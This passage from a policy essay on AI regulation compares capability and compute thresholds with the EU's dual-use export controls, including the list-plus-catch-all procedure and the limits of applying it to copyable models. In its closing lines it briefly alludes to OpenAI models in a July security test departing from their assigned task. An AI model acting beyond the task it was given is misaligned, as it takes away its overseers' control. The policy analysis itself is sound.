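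Even a well-chosen threshold may control these risks only temporarily. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon have abilities comparable to those used in the July attack. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models by using more computation while running. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating the most capable models, accepted that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to focus on regulating how they are used and protecting against dangerous uses. Protecting against cyberattacks would mean finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

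### Export controls on dual-use goods

Governments already combine lists of capabilities with rules about use when they control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The exporter checks its product against a list of technical descriptions. If the product matches one, the exporter normally needs authorisation to send it outside the EU, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.
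2. If the product is not on the list, the exporter still needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that the product may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain other dangerous uses. This rule is known as a catch-all.
3. If the exporter already knows of such an intended use, it must inform the authorities, which decide whether it needs authorisation.

For example, the list includes certain chemical reactors with a volume between 100 and 20,000 litres and a resistant lining such as glass. A company that exports such a reactor with a volume of 500 litres needs authorisation even if the buyer will use it to make perfume. An 80-litre reactor is too small for the list, so the company can usually export it freely. But if the company knows that the buyer wants to make nerve gas, it has to contact the authorities first.

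The list works even if the buyer lies about the use, and the catch-all covers products missing from the list. An AI law could combine the two in the same way. Listed capabilities would require safeguards whatever the developer or its customers intended. For an unlisted capability, the developer would have to act once it learned, or the government told it, that someone planned to use the capability to cause severe harm.

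The list could depend on more than one measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds based on a developer's size, the cost of training, a model's test results and its number of users. It suggests that test results may be appropriate if the aim is to discourage misuse of dual-use capabilities.

In January 2025, a United States rule added the parameters of some unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the country's export control list, but in May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Because the rule relied on a computation threshold, it had the same weaknesses as other such thresholds.

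The comparison with physical goods has limits. Inspectors can measure a reactor's volume, which stays the same, but a model's abilities are harder to measure, and new software can increase them after the sale. Wang and colleagues note that even supporters of regulating AI through computation accept that lists of controlled technologies can quickly become outdated.

A catch-all also works best if the seller knows its customers. A company that sells 40 reactors a year can ask each buyer what the reactor is for, but a chatbot may have millions of users, many of whom reach it through another company's product. The provider would seldom know about a user's dangerous plan unless its monitoring detected it.

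Another difficulty is that anyone with a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, whereas a buyer can't copy a reactor. The EU's controls also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, so they would do little to stop people passing on a model that its developer had already published.

Export law also applies only to transfers across a border, so it would not cover a developer that uses a model only in its own offices. It also does not have to deal with goods that depart from their assigned task. An official checking the end use of OpenAI's models in July would have found a legitimate company carrying out a legitimate security test.
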